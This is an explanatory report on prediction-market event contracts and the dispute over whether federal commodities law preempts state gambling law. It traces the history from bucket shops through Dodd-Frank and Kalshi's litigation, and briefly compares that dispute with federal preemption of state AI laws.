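# Event contracts, state gambling law and the federal preemption of state AI rules

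## What event contracts are and how federal law overrides state law

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. The event can be a hurricane, a cut in interest rates, an Oscar or the result of a football game. Americans trade these contracts on online exchanges called prediction markets, the two largest of which are Kalshi, a New York company, and Polymarket. Exchanges listed event contracts on insured property losses, the weather and other subjects as early as the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The contracts reached a wide public only with the 2024 presidential election, and sports then became the main subject of trading. Combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket reportedly passed $40 billion in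 2025, up from roughly $9 billion the year before. *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, puts sports at about 80% of Kalshi's volume since July 2024.

That growth set off a fight over jurisdiction. Kalshi holds a federal license to run a derivatives exchange, and it maintains that the license lets it offer contracts on sports results in all 50 states. State gambling regulators reply that these contracts are sports bets, and that anyone who takes sports bets in a state needs that state's permission. The Fourth Circuit sided with Maryland against Kalshi on November 17, 2026. By that day, three federal appeals courts had ruled against Kalshi and one had ruled for it (Raymond, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, 2026). New Jersey, which lost the case Kalshi won, had already asked the Supreme Court on September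 2 to settle who regulates the contracts (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026).

### A 60-cent contract and a bet at −150

A "yes" contract on a team to win tonight's game might cost 60 cents. It pays a dollar if the team wins, for a profit of 40 cents, and nothing if the team loses. Someone who buys 250 of these contracts spends $150 and gets back either $250, a profit of $100, or nothing.

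A sportsbook, a business that takes bets on games, would offer the same proposition at odds of −150, which in American notation means a bettor risks $150 to win $100. A customer who puts $150 on a team at the exchange and another who puts $150 on the same team at the sportsbook finish with the same money whichever team wins.

The implied probabilities also match. The gambling news site InGame converts negative odds to a probability by dividing the size of the odds by that size plus 100, so odds of −150 imply 150 / 250, or 60%. The contract's price needs no conversion, since traders commonly read 60 cents as the market's estimate that the event has a 60% chance. A buyer who puts the team's true chance at *p* expects to gain *p* − 0.60 dollars per contract, so the purchase breaks even on average if *p* is 60% and makes money on average if *p* is higher.

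A sportsbook builds its margin into the odds. If it quotes −150 on one team, which implies a 60% chance of winning, it may quote +130 on the other (risk $100 to win $130). That implies a chance of 100 / 230, or about 43.5%. The two probabilities add up to 103.5%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's cut. On an exchange, a trade at 60 cents for "yes" is also a trade at 40 cents for "no." Those prices add up to exactly one dollar, and the exchange typically earns a transaction fee instead, as Sports Illustrated's *Prediction Markets vs. Sports Betting* explains.

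The two traders' 60 and 40 cents make up the winner's dollar, so the winner's gain comes from the other trader. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes one participant buying from another at the market price, with the full dollar going to whichever is right. A sportsbook, by contrast, takes the other side of its customers' bets, sets the price, and gains when they lose.

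Prices on the exchange also keep moving until the event is over, and a trader can sell before then. Suppose the team takes an early lead and the contract climbs from 60 cents to 80. A holder who bought at 60 can sell at 80 and keep the 20-cent gain even if the team then loses. If the quarterback is injured instead and the price drops to 35, selling limits the loss to 25 cents, rather than the full 60 if the team loses. tastytrade's *prediction markets*, a broker's page for its customers, also describes being able to close a position at the current price.

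Kalshi has relied on these differences in court, arguing that it takes no side in any trade, sets no odds and does not profit from its customers' losses. Judges Nelson and Lee (2026) gave these arguments little weight in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Nevada. They pointed out that an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on the exchange largely as a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can always find a counterparty. They added that the federal definition at issue does not exclude a contract because the counterparty is a casino or sportsbook, although it does exclude agreements with a few others, such as a Federal Reserve Bank. Kalshi's range of contracts also does not look much like that of a commodities exchange. Judge Roth, dissenting from Judge Porter's (2026) opinion for the Third Circuit in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*, looked up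 Kalshi's page for a professional football game in January 2026. Besides the winner, it offered contracts on the margin of victory, the total points and whether a named receiver would score a touchdown, all of which sportsbooks also sell.

### Who regulates which product

States regulate sports betting. Tennessee requires sportsbooks such as FanDuel and DraftKings to hold a license, protect consumers and pay taxes, as the Tennessee Attorney General (2026) noted in announcing the state's appeal against Kalshi. New York taxes online gambling revenue at 51% and collected more than $1 billion from that tax in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets*, a brief for state legislators (Hooshidary, 2026). Texas, California and Georgia do not allow sports betting at all.

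The federal government is responsible for regulating derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the level of an interest rate. The textbook user is a hedger, such as an airline that buys a futures contract to fix what it will pay for jet fuel next year. A speculator may take the other side. Part of the dispute over event contracts is whether anybody uses a contract on a football game to hedge.

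The Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) is the federal law that governs futures, options and swaps, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it. The CFTC licenses exchanges as designated contract markets (DCMs). Kalshi became a DCM in 2020 after a nine-month review. Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a DCM. Swaps are a class of derivative that includes some contracts whose payment depends on an event with a potential economic consequence. Much of the litigation depends on whether a team's victory is such an event.

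A good deal of money depends on whether the 60-cent contract is a bet or a swap. If it is a bet, Kalshi needs a license and owes gambling taxes in each state that licenses betting, and must stay out of the others. If it is a swap on a licensed exchange, and the CFTC's jurisdiction excludes state regulation, one federal license covers the whole country. Hooshidary warns that states may then lose the power to tax the activity as gambling. Sportsbooks would still owe gambling taxes.

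Most states have had a legal sports betting business to protect only since 2018. Several allowed some form of sports betting before 1992, when Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act. The act barred states from authorizing sports betting but exempted Nevada's existing sportsbooks. New Jersey wanted to authorize it anyway, and the sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck the act down. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate people and businesses directly but may not dictate which laws state legislatures pass or keep. The act broke this rule because it forbade states to permit sports betting instead of making sports betting a federal crime. The leagues had defended the act as ordinary preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but the Court said a valid preemption provision has to regulate private actors, not the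 states themselves.

*Murphy* left Congress free to regulate sports gambling itself, but if it chose not to, the Court wrote, "each State is free to act on its own." Nearly 40 states had legalized some form of sports betting by July 2025, according to Judge Roth. The states cite *Murphy* to support their freedom to act, while Kalshi responds that Congress did act, through the CEA.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

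Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Courts recognize three main grounds for finding a conflict.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In such cases, judges only have to decide which state laws the statute covers, though that can be difficult.

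Field preemption occurs when federal law regulates an area so completely that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Congress does not have to say explicitly that it is overriding state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Arizona could not add its own penalties for immigrants who failed to carry federal registration papers, because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registration.

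Conflict preemption occurs when a state law contradicts or obstructs a federal one. Sometimes nobody can obey both laws, as would happen if a federal rule required a red warning label and a state required the same label to be black. More often, the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Massachusetts once penalized companies that did business with Burma, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court struck down the law because it undercut the president's control over federal sanctions. A state rule does not conflict with federal law merely because it is stricter. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue a drugmaker under state law for an inadequate warning, even though federal regulators had approved the label.

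The three grounds overlap, as the Supreme Court has acknowledged, and a litigant will usually plead all of them, as Kalshi did in Nevada. The outcome can depend on how judges choose to describe the regulated activity. Porter defined the field as trading on a federally licensed exchange, which is plainly a federal matter, and New Jersey lost. Nelson and Lee accepted that Congress had occupied the field of swaps on such exchanges, but they took Nevada's laws to regulate gambling, which Congress had left to the states, and Nevada won.

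### Savings clauses and the presumption against preemption

Congress often includes a savings clause in a statute to preserve state law or state jurisdiction. A federal product-safety law might provide, for example, that nothing in it stops a state from setting a higher standard. The CEA's savings clause provides that nothing in the section shall "supersede or limit" the jurisdiction of state regulators, but it begins with the words "Except as hereinabove provided," and the text just above it gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps. The Third and Ninth Circuits, which disagree about nearly everything else in these cases, both read the clause as leaving that exclusive jurisdiction intact. Judge Roth thought the clause was incompatible with the claim that Congress had displaced all state law in the field.

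When the text of a federal statute leaves doubt about whether it overrides state law, courts apply the presumption against preemption. They do not read the statute to displace traditional state powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest" purpose, as the Supreme Court put it in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947). For example, if a federal food-labeling law were vague about whether it also covered kitchen hygiene, states would keep the power to inspect kitchens.

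The presumption against preemption seems to fit gambling, since the Supreme Court treated suppressing gambling as a matter for the states as early as 1905. Judge Roth gave the presumption great weight, which would decide a close case for the state. Porter replied that no presumption can overcome the text of the act, and that states have traditionally regulated gambling only inside their own borders, so the presumption does not protect them when the gambling is interstate. Roth answered that New Jersey claimed authority only over betting that takes place in New Jersey. Both descriptions have some merit when an app matches traders from all over the country.

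It is also unclear whether the presumption applies when Congress has written an express preemption clause. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court said in passing that judges should look to the plain wording instead, and lower courts have not settled on what it meant. The Ninth Circuit panel remarked that the presumption would have made Nevada's "a much easier case," but declined to use it. The presumption is best understood as a way to decide close cases, and the panel did not see this one as close. It decided that sports contracts are probably not swaps and therefore fall outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, so Nevada won without the presumption.

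### The connection to state AI laws

The same doctrines bear on artificial intelligence. States have passed AI laws, Congress has passed no general one as of December 2026, and federal officials want to displace the state laws. In both disputes, a single set of federal rules would spare companies from following different rules in every state, and the states appeal to their traditional power to protect their residents. Few published works compare the two disputes, so most of the comparison has to be inferred from the statutes and rulings. Kalshi can cite the words "exclusive jurisdiction" in a federal statute and argue about their reach, but an opponent of a state AI law has no general federal AI statute to cite.

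## How federal commodities law came to cover contracts on events

Americans argued over whether trading on future prices was business or gambling long before the federal government regulated it. In the late nineteenth century, many towns had bucket shops, storefronts where customers could bet on the price of grain or stocks without anyone buying either. The shop took the other side of each bet, as a sportsbook does today. Suppose wheat for May delivery stood at 90 cents a bushel on the Chicago Board of Trade, the leading grain exchange. A customer who expected a rise would put down a small deposit and "buy" 1,000 bushels from the shop, which sent no order to Chicago. If the price rose to 92 cents, the shop paid the customer $20, and if it fell to 88 cents, the customer owed the shop $20.

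### Bucket shops and the wheat pit

Bucket shops depended on the exchange's prices, which they received by telegraph. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), they had names such as the Public Grain Exchange, and members of the Board of Trade frequented them, so a casual observer saw no difference between the two businesses. Several states outlawed bucket shops in the 1880s. Illinois did so with an 1887 statute against places that permitted "pretended" buying and selling of grain, in which nobody intended to deliver the grain or pay for it.

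The Board of Trade tried to cut bucket shops off from its prices by letting telegraph companies pass on its quotations only to customers who signed a contract and did not run such shops. The Christie Grain and Stock Company refused to sign but used the quotations anyway. When the Board sued to stop it, the company argued that the Board itself ran the greatest bucket shop of all, and that no court should protect the product of an illegal business.

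The company had some evidence, since nobody delivered any grain in at least three-quarters of the trades in the Board's grain pit. A member who had agreed both to buy and to sell 5,000 bushels in May cancelled one contract against the other and paid or collected the difference in price. Sometimes the chain was longer. If A had sold to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, the members' clerks could compare their books and cancel all four contracts.

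Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the company's defense in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.* (1905), with three justices dissenting. If the four members in the ring had actually delivered their wheat, he reasoned, each would have ended up where he began, so cancelling the contracts had "all the effects of delivery." The contracts were binding when the members made them, so a buyer who expected to settle in cash but could be required to take the wheat had made a real purchase. Buyers who agreed from the outset only to pay the difference in price, Holmes wrote, stood on "different ground." Many of the pit's contracts also had a business use. A manufacturer who had promised goods at a fixed price could buy futures to protect himself against a rise in the cost of his materials. Holmes defended speculators too, calling their work "the self-adjustment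 of society to the probable," though he conceded that incompetent people ruined themselves by copying the competent.

Holmes did not need any of this to decide the case. He held that the Board could protect its quotations even if the trades behind them were illegal, since even a criminal can own the crime statistics he collects. He was also interpreting an Illinois statute, and nobody claimed that federal law shielded the exchange from Illinois. The Board's own lawyer, answering a charge that its contracts violated the federal antitrust act, urged the justices not to assume, without clear language, that Congress had meant to nullify state laws against bucket shops. The states now make much the same argument against Kalshi.

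The bucket shops were gone by about 1915. Holmes's distinction has held up less well than his result, at least for event contracts. A contract on a football game involves nothing to deliver, and both sides know from the start that it can only end in a payment. Congress has since reversed the distinction. The definition of a swap in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, where the CEA now appears, excludes a sale of a nonfinancial commodity for later delivery if the parties intend to deliver it.

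### A federal act that left state gambling law alone

Congress passed the Grain Futures Act in 1922, and federal officials began to designate exchanges as contract markets. Designation did not protect an exchange's members from state law. The Missouri Supreme Court's *State v. Christopher* (1927) describes the prosecution of a member of the Kansas City and Chicago boards of trade. Both sides agreed that the boards were contract markets under the federal act, but the trial judge found him guilty in 1925 and fined him $1,000, and he appealed.

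In *Dickson v. Uhlmann Grain Co.* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal Grain Futures Act did not supersede state laws against gambling in grain futures. Uhlmann, an Illinois broker, had sued A. P. Dickson of Missouri, and customers in four similar cases, for fees and advances on grain futures. The trial judge found that Uhlmann had actually placed the orders on exchanges, but that they were a cover for gambling between broker and customer, since neither intended any delivery. Missouri's Bucket Shop Law made such deals void, so the customers owed nothing. An appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court. Justice Brandeis's opinion also found that the Missouri law did not conflict with the federal act. Three justices dissented over whether the Missouri law covered these trades, but they agreed with him about the federal act.

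*Dickson* went further than the fight against bucket shops, because it applied state law to orders that had reached a real exchange. It is a helpful precedent for the states, but its weakness is that the 1922 act gave no federal agency exclusive jurisdiction.

### The 1974 grant of exclusive jurisdiction

Congress widened the act in 1936 and renamed it the Commodity Exchange Act. According to Porter, the act did not preempt state regulation at first, which left a patchwork of state rules. In 1974 Congress moved authority over futures from the secretary of agriculture to the new CFTC. It also extended the definition of a commodity from a list of farm products to almost everything else, including "all services, rights, and interests" in which people trade futures now or may later. The definition is partly circular, since an interest becomes a commodity once somebody trades futures on it. Congress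 has excluded only onions and movie box office receipts.

The 1974 law also gave the CFTC its exclusive jurisdiction, now in section 2(a)(1)(A) of Title 7. That section now gives the agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over transactions "involving swaps or contracts of sale of a commodity for future delivery" on a DCM or another exchange. The 2005 edition of the U.S. Code has the same grant without the word "swaps," which Congress added in 2010.

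The word "exclusive" does not specify whom the grant excludes. The savings clause that follows protects the jurisdiction of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, "or other regulatory authorities" under federal or state law. One could infer that Congress was dividing financial markets among financial regulators and was not thinking of gambling commissions, though "other regulatory authorities" is broad enough to include them. The clause also opens with "Except as hereinabove provided," so it does not protect state authority over exchange trading if the grant excludes every other regulator of that trading. States would lose no authority if the grant only divides work among financial regulators.

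The next sentence, which lacks the opening exception, preserves the jurisdiction "conferred on courts of the United States or any State." Jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case, so the sentence clearly lets people keep suing in state courts. It is less clear whether a state court may then apply the state's gambling law to a trade on a federal exchange.

Congress complicated the exclusive grant in 2010 by making it apply "except to the extent otherwise provided" in that year's law on swaps. That law has a savings clause, which preserves the authority that any "Federal or State agency" has under other laws, unless the 2010 amendments provide otherwise. One of those amendments added swaps to the exclusive grant. The provisions are therefore circular, because each makes an exception for the other.

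### What Congress gave back to the states, and what it took

The 1974 grant covered trading both on and off the licensed exchanges, which made it hard for states to use their own laws against, for example, a swindler who sold futures by telephone. Congress addressed this in a 1982 law, signed in January 1983, by adding section 16(e). The section kept the CEA from preempting state statutes as applied to transactions off the licensed exchanges, or to people who had failed to register with the CFTC as required.

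Section 16(e) preserves state law for trading off the exchanges. It is reasonable to infer that Congress thought state law did not apply on the exchanges, but Congress did not write that down. The section lists only cases in which federal law does not displace state law.

The list in section 16(e)(1) of the current U.S. Code is also ambiguous. It preserves state statutes for a transaction that is not on a registered exchange, not on a foreign exchange, or not subject to the CFTC's rules on options and certain leveraged contracts. A trade on Kalshi fails the first condition because Kalshi is a registered exchange, but it meets the second because Kalshi is not a foreign exchange. If meeting any one condition is enough, state law survives for every trade on every American exchange, and the first condition has no purpose. The more sensible reading is that the section preserves state law only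 for a trade that meets all three conditions.

Congress first mentioned gambling law in section 16(e) in 1992. By then banks and large companies were trading swaps privately, and the 1982 provision had left private trades to state law. A party that lost money on a swap could argue, as Dickson had, that the contract was a void wager. Congress blocked that argument for private trades that the CFTC had exempted from regulation. In the 1997 edition of the U.S. Code, state laws on gaming and bucket shops no longer apply to the exempted trades, although general antifraud laws do.

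In the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, Congress expressly preempted state gambling law for a short list of transactions. For these, the CEA "shall supersede and preempt" state and local laws on gaming and bucket shops, apart from general antifraud laws. The list named certain electronic markets for professionals, several kinds of private deals that the 2000 act had excluded from most regulation, and contracts that the CFTC had exempted. It did not include trades on a DCM. In 2010 Congress shortened the list and repealed the section that defined the electronic markets, but left the reference to them in place.

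Congress therefore knew how to displace state gambling laws explicitly, and it did not do so for licensed exchanges. A state can fairly argue that the omission was deliberate. An exchange can reply that Congress needed to address only off-exchange contracts, because the 1974 grant already covered trading on exchanges. That reply fits the history, since the list began as protection for private swaps. Oddly, though, it means that a private contract the CFTC has exempted from regulation gets explicit protection from state gambling law, while any protection for a contract on a fully regulated exchange has to be implied.

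### How events entered the statute

The 2000 act also brought events into the CEA. Its definition of "excluded commodity" includes an occurrence or contingency, such as a hurricane, that is "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract and "associated with a financial, commercial, or economic consequence."

The same act removed the main federal screen against contracts that had no business use. Until 2000, an exchange had to show the CFTC, before listing a new futures contract, that trading in it would not be "contrary to the public interest." The Congressional Research Service explains that the CFTC took this to include an economic purpose test, which required a reasonable expectation that people would use the contract for hedging or for pricing goods "on more than an occasional basis." A contract on the winner of a football game would have had difficulty passing this test. Holmes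 had tried to do roughly the same thing in 1905, but he looked at what the parties had promised to deliver instead of what the contract was good for. Congress abolished the public interest requirement along with prior approval, so an exchange could list a contract on its own certification. Lawmakers wanted, among other things, to "streamline and eliminate unnecessary regulation" of futures exchanges.

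### The 2010 definition of a swap

After private swaps contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress brought most of them under federal regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It needed a definition of "swap" that banks could not easily avoid by rewording their contracts. Section 1a(47)(A)(ii) of the Commodity Exchange Act, often called the event prong, covers any contract for a payment that depends on whether, or to what extent, an event or contingency occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence."

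Several of these words could bear a narrow or a wide meaning:

- **"Associated with."** A victory in a playoff game may fill the bars near the stadium and raise the price of the team's advertising. Congress did not specify whether that link is close enough, or whether the consequence has to belong to the event itself, as flood damage belongs to a flood.
- **"Potential."** Almost any event might have some economic consequence. The word does not appear in the 2000 definition of an excluded commodity, which otherwise uses nearly the same phrase.
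- **"Consequence."** If the gains and losses of the people who made the contract count, every bet is a swap, because every bet has a financial consequence for the bettors. If they do not count, somebody else has to be affected.
- **"Event."** A football game is an event. The victory of one team could be an event too, or it could be merely the way in which the event turned out.

The rest of the definition supports arguments on both sides. A neighboring clause names 22 familiar kinds of swap, including interest rate, weather, energy and metal swaps, and none resembles a bet on a game. But none of the ten exclusions Congress wrote into the definition mentions gambling. Judges have disagreed over how much weight to give these features.

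Congress directly addressed the overlap between swaps and insurance, which is regulated mainly by the states. A credit default swap pays if a borrower fails to repay a loan, much as an insurance policy on the loan would. Section 16(h) therefore provides that a swap "shall not be considered to be insurance" and that no state may regulate it as an insurance contract. Congress wrote no similar provision about gambling, which favors the states. However, the insurance provision covers all swaps, including the private ones that section 16(e) would otherwise have left to state law. An exchange can therefore argue that Congress needed explicit words only for private swaps, not for those traded on a DCM.

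### The Special Rule

Dodd-Frank also restored a small part of the public-interest review that Congress had abolished ten years earlier. Under the Special Rule, section 7a-2(c)(5)(C), the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is "contrary to the public interest" if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule. No exchange may list a contract once the CFTC has made that determination.

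Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas explained the purpose on the Senate floor in 2010, in remarks that Judge Roth quoted in her dissent from Porter's opinion. Lincoln warned that somebody could easily build an event contract around the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament, and that such contracts "would not serve any real commercial purpose." One senator's explanation does not bind anyone, and Lincoln has since taken the other side, joining six other former members of Congress in a brief supporting Kalshi in the New Jersey case.

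The drafting is loose. "May" gives the CFTC a choice, but Congress did not say what happens to a gaming contract if the CFTC never decides. "Involve" could describe the event, so that a contract on a poker tournament involves gaming and a contract on an election does not. It could also describe the trading, in which case staking money on the election might itself be gaming. Congress did not define "gaming," and the CFTC conceded in 2011 that the term "is not susceptible to easy definition." The provision also refers to a section 1a(2)(i), which does not exist, as the editors of the U.S. Code point out in a footnote.

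The rule mentions state law only once, in the category for activity that is unlawful under "any Federal or State law." New Jersey's constitution bans betting on games played by the state's own college teams, so a contract on one of those games might fall into this category if the rule's word "involve" covers the trading itself. A state could argue from the phrase that Congress expected state gambling laws to remain in force alongside the CFTC's review. An exchange could answer that Congress made a violation of state law one reason for the CFTC to ban a contract, and left that decision to the CFTC.

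## How an exchange gets a new contract onto the market

A licensed exchange can offer a new event contract to the public one business day after it notifies the CFTC, which does not have to respond. The sports contracts now in dispute reached the market this way.

### License and certification

A company that wants to sell event contracts to the general public must first become a DCM, because ordinary customers may trade swaps only on a DCM. Institutions and very wealthy investors may also trade them privately. The CFTC first licensed a prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004. DCM applications have increased recently, mostly from companies that want to run prediction markets and little else, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026).

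A licensed exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation," and it must enforce their terms and watch trading for signs of price distortion. The CFTC examines the company before granting the license but does not have to examine each contract it later lists.

An exchange can still ask the CFTC to approve a contract in advance, and the agency must approve it unless it finds that the contract would violate the CEA or CFTC rules. Media Derivatives, a small exchange, did this in March 2010 for contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. The CFTC considered whether box office receipts were a commodity, whether anyone could falsify the figures and whether film companies could use the contracts to hedge. It approved the contracts in June. A month later Congress banned trading in box office receipts, so nobody traded them.

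Self-certification is much faster. The exchange judges for itself whether the contract is lawful and sends the CFTC a written statement that the contract complies with the CEA and the agency's rules. If the statement arrives on Monday, trading can begin on Tuesday.

### What the CFTC can do after a filing

The CFTC describes its power to stop a self-certified contract as limited. It can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement case, for instance by alleging that the contract is too easy to manipulate.

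The Special Rule gives the CFTC a further power over contracts that involve gaming, war, unlawful activity or another listed subject. Under Rule 40.11, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 to carry out the Special Rule, the agency can open a 90-day review of such a contract. It must ask the exchange to suspend the contract during the review, and at the end it must issue an order approving or disapproving the contract.

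Millett (2024), in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, assumed that an exchange cannot list or trade a contract during the review. But the CFTC now maintains that no statute obliges an exchange to comply with a request to suspend listing or trading.

Rule 40.11 provides that an exchange "shall not list" a contract that involves gaming or the other listed subjects, and it does not mention the public interest. A court brief filed against Kalshi argues from this that the CFTC banned all gaming contracts in 2011. If so, no exchange could truthfully certify a contract on a football game. The CFTC rejects that reading because the statute provides only that the agency "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest. The agency's practice supports the CFTC's reading, since it has banned contracts under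 the Special Rule only twice and made a separate finding about the public interest both times.

If the CFTC does nothing, the contract stays on the market. The agency has not approved it, but the exchange does not need approval.

### Election markets that ran on a letter

Two academic markets offered election contracts for years without a license. The University of Iowa's business school runs the Iowa Electronic Markets for teaching and research, and people have traded there on elections since 1988. In 1992 the CFTC's staff gave the university a no-action letter, which the staff replaced with a broader one in 1993. In such a letter, the staff promises not to recommend enforcement as long as the recipient meets certain conditions, but does not declare the activity legal.

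PredictIt, a political market set up by Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, received a similar letter in 2014. Iowa could admit up to 2,000 traders to each election market and let each risk up to $500. PredictIt could admit up to 5,000 at $850 each, for a total of $4.25 million per market. Kalshi later proposed to let some customers put up to $100 million into a single election contract.

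In August 2022 the CFTC's staff withdrew PredictIt's letter. Traders and others sued, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit blocked the withdrawal while the case continued, because the agency had not adequately explained it. Kalshi (2023) cited the ruling in its complaint against the CFTC as evidence that political markets were already widespread. PredictIt stayed open, and in July 2025 the staff amended the letter so that an American nonprofit could take over the market.

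A no-action letter is a weaker permission than a listing on a DCM. The staff sets the letter's conditions and can try to withdraw it, though the PredictIt case shows that a court may require the staff to give reasons. A DCM that has certified a contract has a right to offer it until the agency finds something wrong with it.

### Nadex and ErisX

The North American Derivatives Exchange, or Nadex, was the first licensed exchange to try election contracts. It certified contracts on which party would win each chamber of Congress in 2012 and on ten presidential candidates. The CFTC opened a review in January 2012 and banned the contracts on April 2.

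The commissioners reasoned that "gaming" meant gambling and that buying an election contract was much like betting on an election. To decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, they revived the economic purpose test, which Congress had dropped in 2000. They based this on what senators had said about the Special Rule in 2010. The commissioners thought that nobody could predict the economic effects of an election precisely enough to hedge against them, and that the contracts might also harm the integrity of elections. The CFTC now considers reviving the test a mistake.

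The next attempt came in December 2020, when an exchange called ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games that copied the three standard sports bets: the winner, the point spread (the margin of victory) and the total points. ErisX planned to admit only large traders with a commercial connection to the games, such as sportsbooks, stadium owners and vendors.

ErisX had a better claim to a hedging purpose than anyone who has listed sports contracts since. A sportsbook whose customers have bet heavily on the home team will lose money if that team wins, so it could buy contracts on the team and use the payout to cover some of its losses. A stadium vendor could use them to protect itself against the drop in attendance that comes with a losing season.

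The CFTC opened a review eight days after it received the filing, because the contracts might involve gaming or unlawful activity. ErisX withdrew them on March 22, 2021, one day before the review was due to end. Commissioner Brian Quintenz later disclosed that the staff had drafted an order to ban them. The commissioners never voted on the order, so the agency did not decide whether a contract on a football game was contrary to the public interest.

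### Kalshi v. CFTC

On June 12, 2023, Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control the House or the Senate. Candidates, campaign staff and employees of polling organizations could not trade them. The CFTC opened a review eleven days later, over the dissent of two of its five commissioners, and banned the contracts on September 22.

In banning the contracts, the commissioners interpreted the word "involve" in the Special Rule to cover any contract whose trading amounted to one of the listed activities, even if the underlying event did not. They reasoned that trading these contracts was gaming, because buyers staked money on a contest between other people, and unlawful activity, because many states prohibit betting on elections. They also found the contracts contrary to the public interest, for roughly the reasons they had given in the Nadex order and because the contracts might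 encourage people to spread misinformation.

Kalshi sued in November 2023, and Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its favor on September 12, 2024 (*KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*). The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so she interpreted the Special Rule for herself.

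Cobb began with the dictionary, which defines "gaming" as playing games, or playing games for stakes, and an election is not a game. The CFTC preferred a definition of gambling that covered staking money on any "contingent event." That would include every event contract, but Congress had let the agency review only a few kinds. The CFTC also offered a narrower definition, which covered bets on a "contest of others," but it took those words from a federal internet gambling law that uses them to define "bet or wager," not "gaming." Cobb also noted that the agency had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, which are a contest.

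She rejected the CFTC's reading of "involve" because it did not work for every subject on the list. Buying a contract can never amount to war, terrorism or assassination, so for those subjects the word has to refer to the event on which the contract pays. She saw no reason to give it another meaning for gaming and unlawful activity. The CFTC's reading would also have let the agency review every event contract, because many states define gambling as staking money on any uncertain event, and trading any such contract would therefore "involve" something unlawful somewhere.

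The CFTC answered that the CEA preempts state laws that ban event contracts in general, so those laws could not make a trade on a DCM unlawful. This now looks significant because the agency was already relying on preemption while it was fighting Kalshi. Cobb could not see why the CEA would preempt a state's general ban but not its ban on election betting. She remarked that the CEA preempts state law over derivatives markets, but expressly declined to decide how far the Special Rule displaces state law. No state was a party to the case.

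Because the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, Cobb did not consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. She set the ban aside, and Kalshi listed the contracts that day. They traded for about eight hours before the appeals court halted trading while it considered the CFTC's request for a stay, which would suspend the ruling during the appeal.

The appeals court refused the stay on October 2, about a month before the election. Millett called the legal question "close and difficult," but she did not have to answer it because the CFTC had not shown, as a stay requires, that irreparable harm was likely without one. The agency's main example was an apparently fake 2017 poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. The price of a Stabenow contract on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 that day and finished at 70. Kid Rock never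 ran and Stabenow won, so Millett found no lasting effect. She also pointed out that if the danger was so pressing, the agency could have used the Special Rule to write a regulation against election contracts, but had not done so in the seven years since the poll.

The refusal left the CFTC free to return with better evidence, and the appeal continued into 2025. By then the agency's leadership had changed. On May 5, 2025, days after cancelling a public roundtable on event contracts, the CFTC moved to drop the appeal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Matthews and Prentice, writing for Reuters, cited a source who put the vote at 3–0, with one commissioner abstaining. As a result, no appeals court reviewed Cobb's definitions. Her ruling ended the ban on Kalshi's contracts, but a trial judge's reading of a statute does not bind other courts.

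### What Kalshi said about sports

To win, Kalshi had to distinguish elections from games, and it counted sports as games. In its complaint, it said that buying an election contract was "nothing like betting on a game of chance or even the Super Bowl." On appeal, it argued that Congress had not wanted sports betting on derivatives exchanges, but added that most sports betting was illegal when Congress wrote the Special Rule and that this had since changed. At the oral argument in January 2025, its lawyers repeated that sports betting is gaming because "[a] football game is a game," according to the law firm Brownstein's commentary *Kalshi v. CFTC Challenges Contracts on Political Events*.

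Cobb agreed with them on this point. When the CFTC objected that her approach would leave out the sports events Senator Lincoln had named in 2010, she replied that contracts on all of them could fall within the gaming category. Her ruling therefore allowed election contracts but left open a ban on sports contracts.

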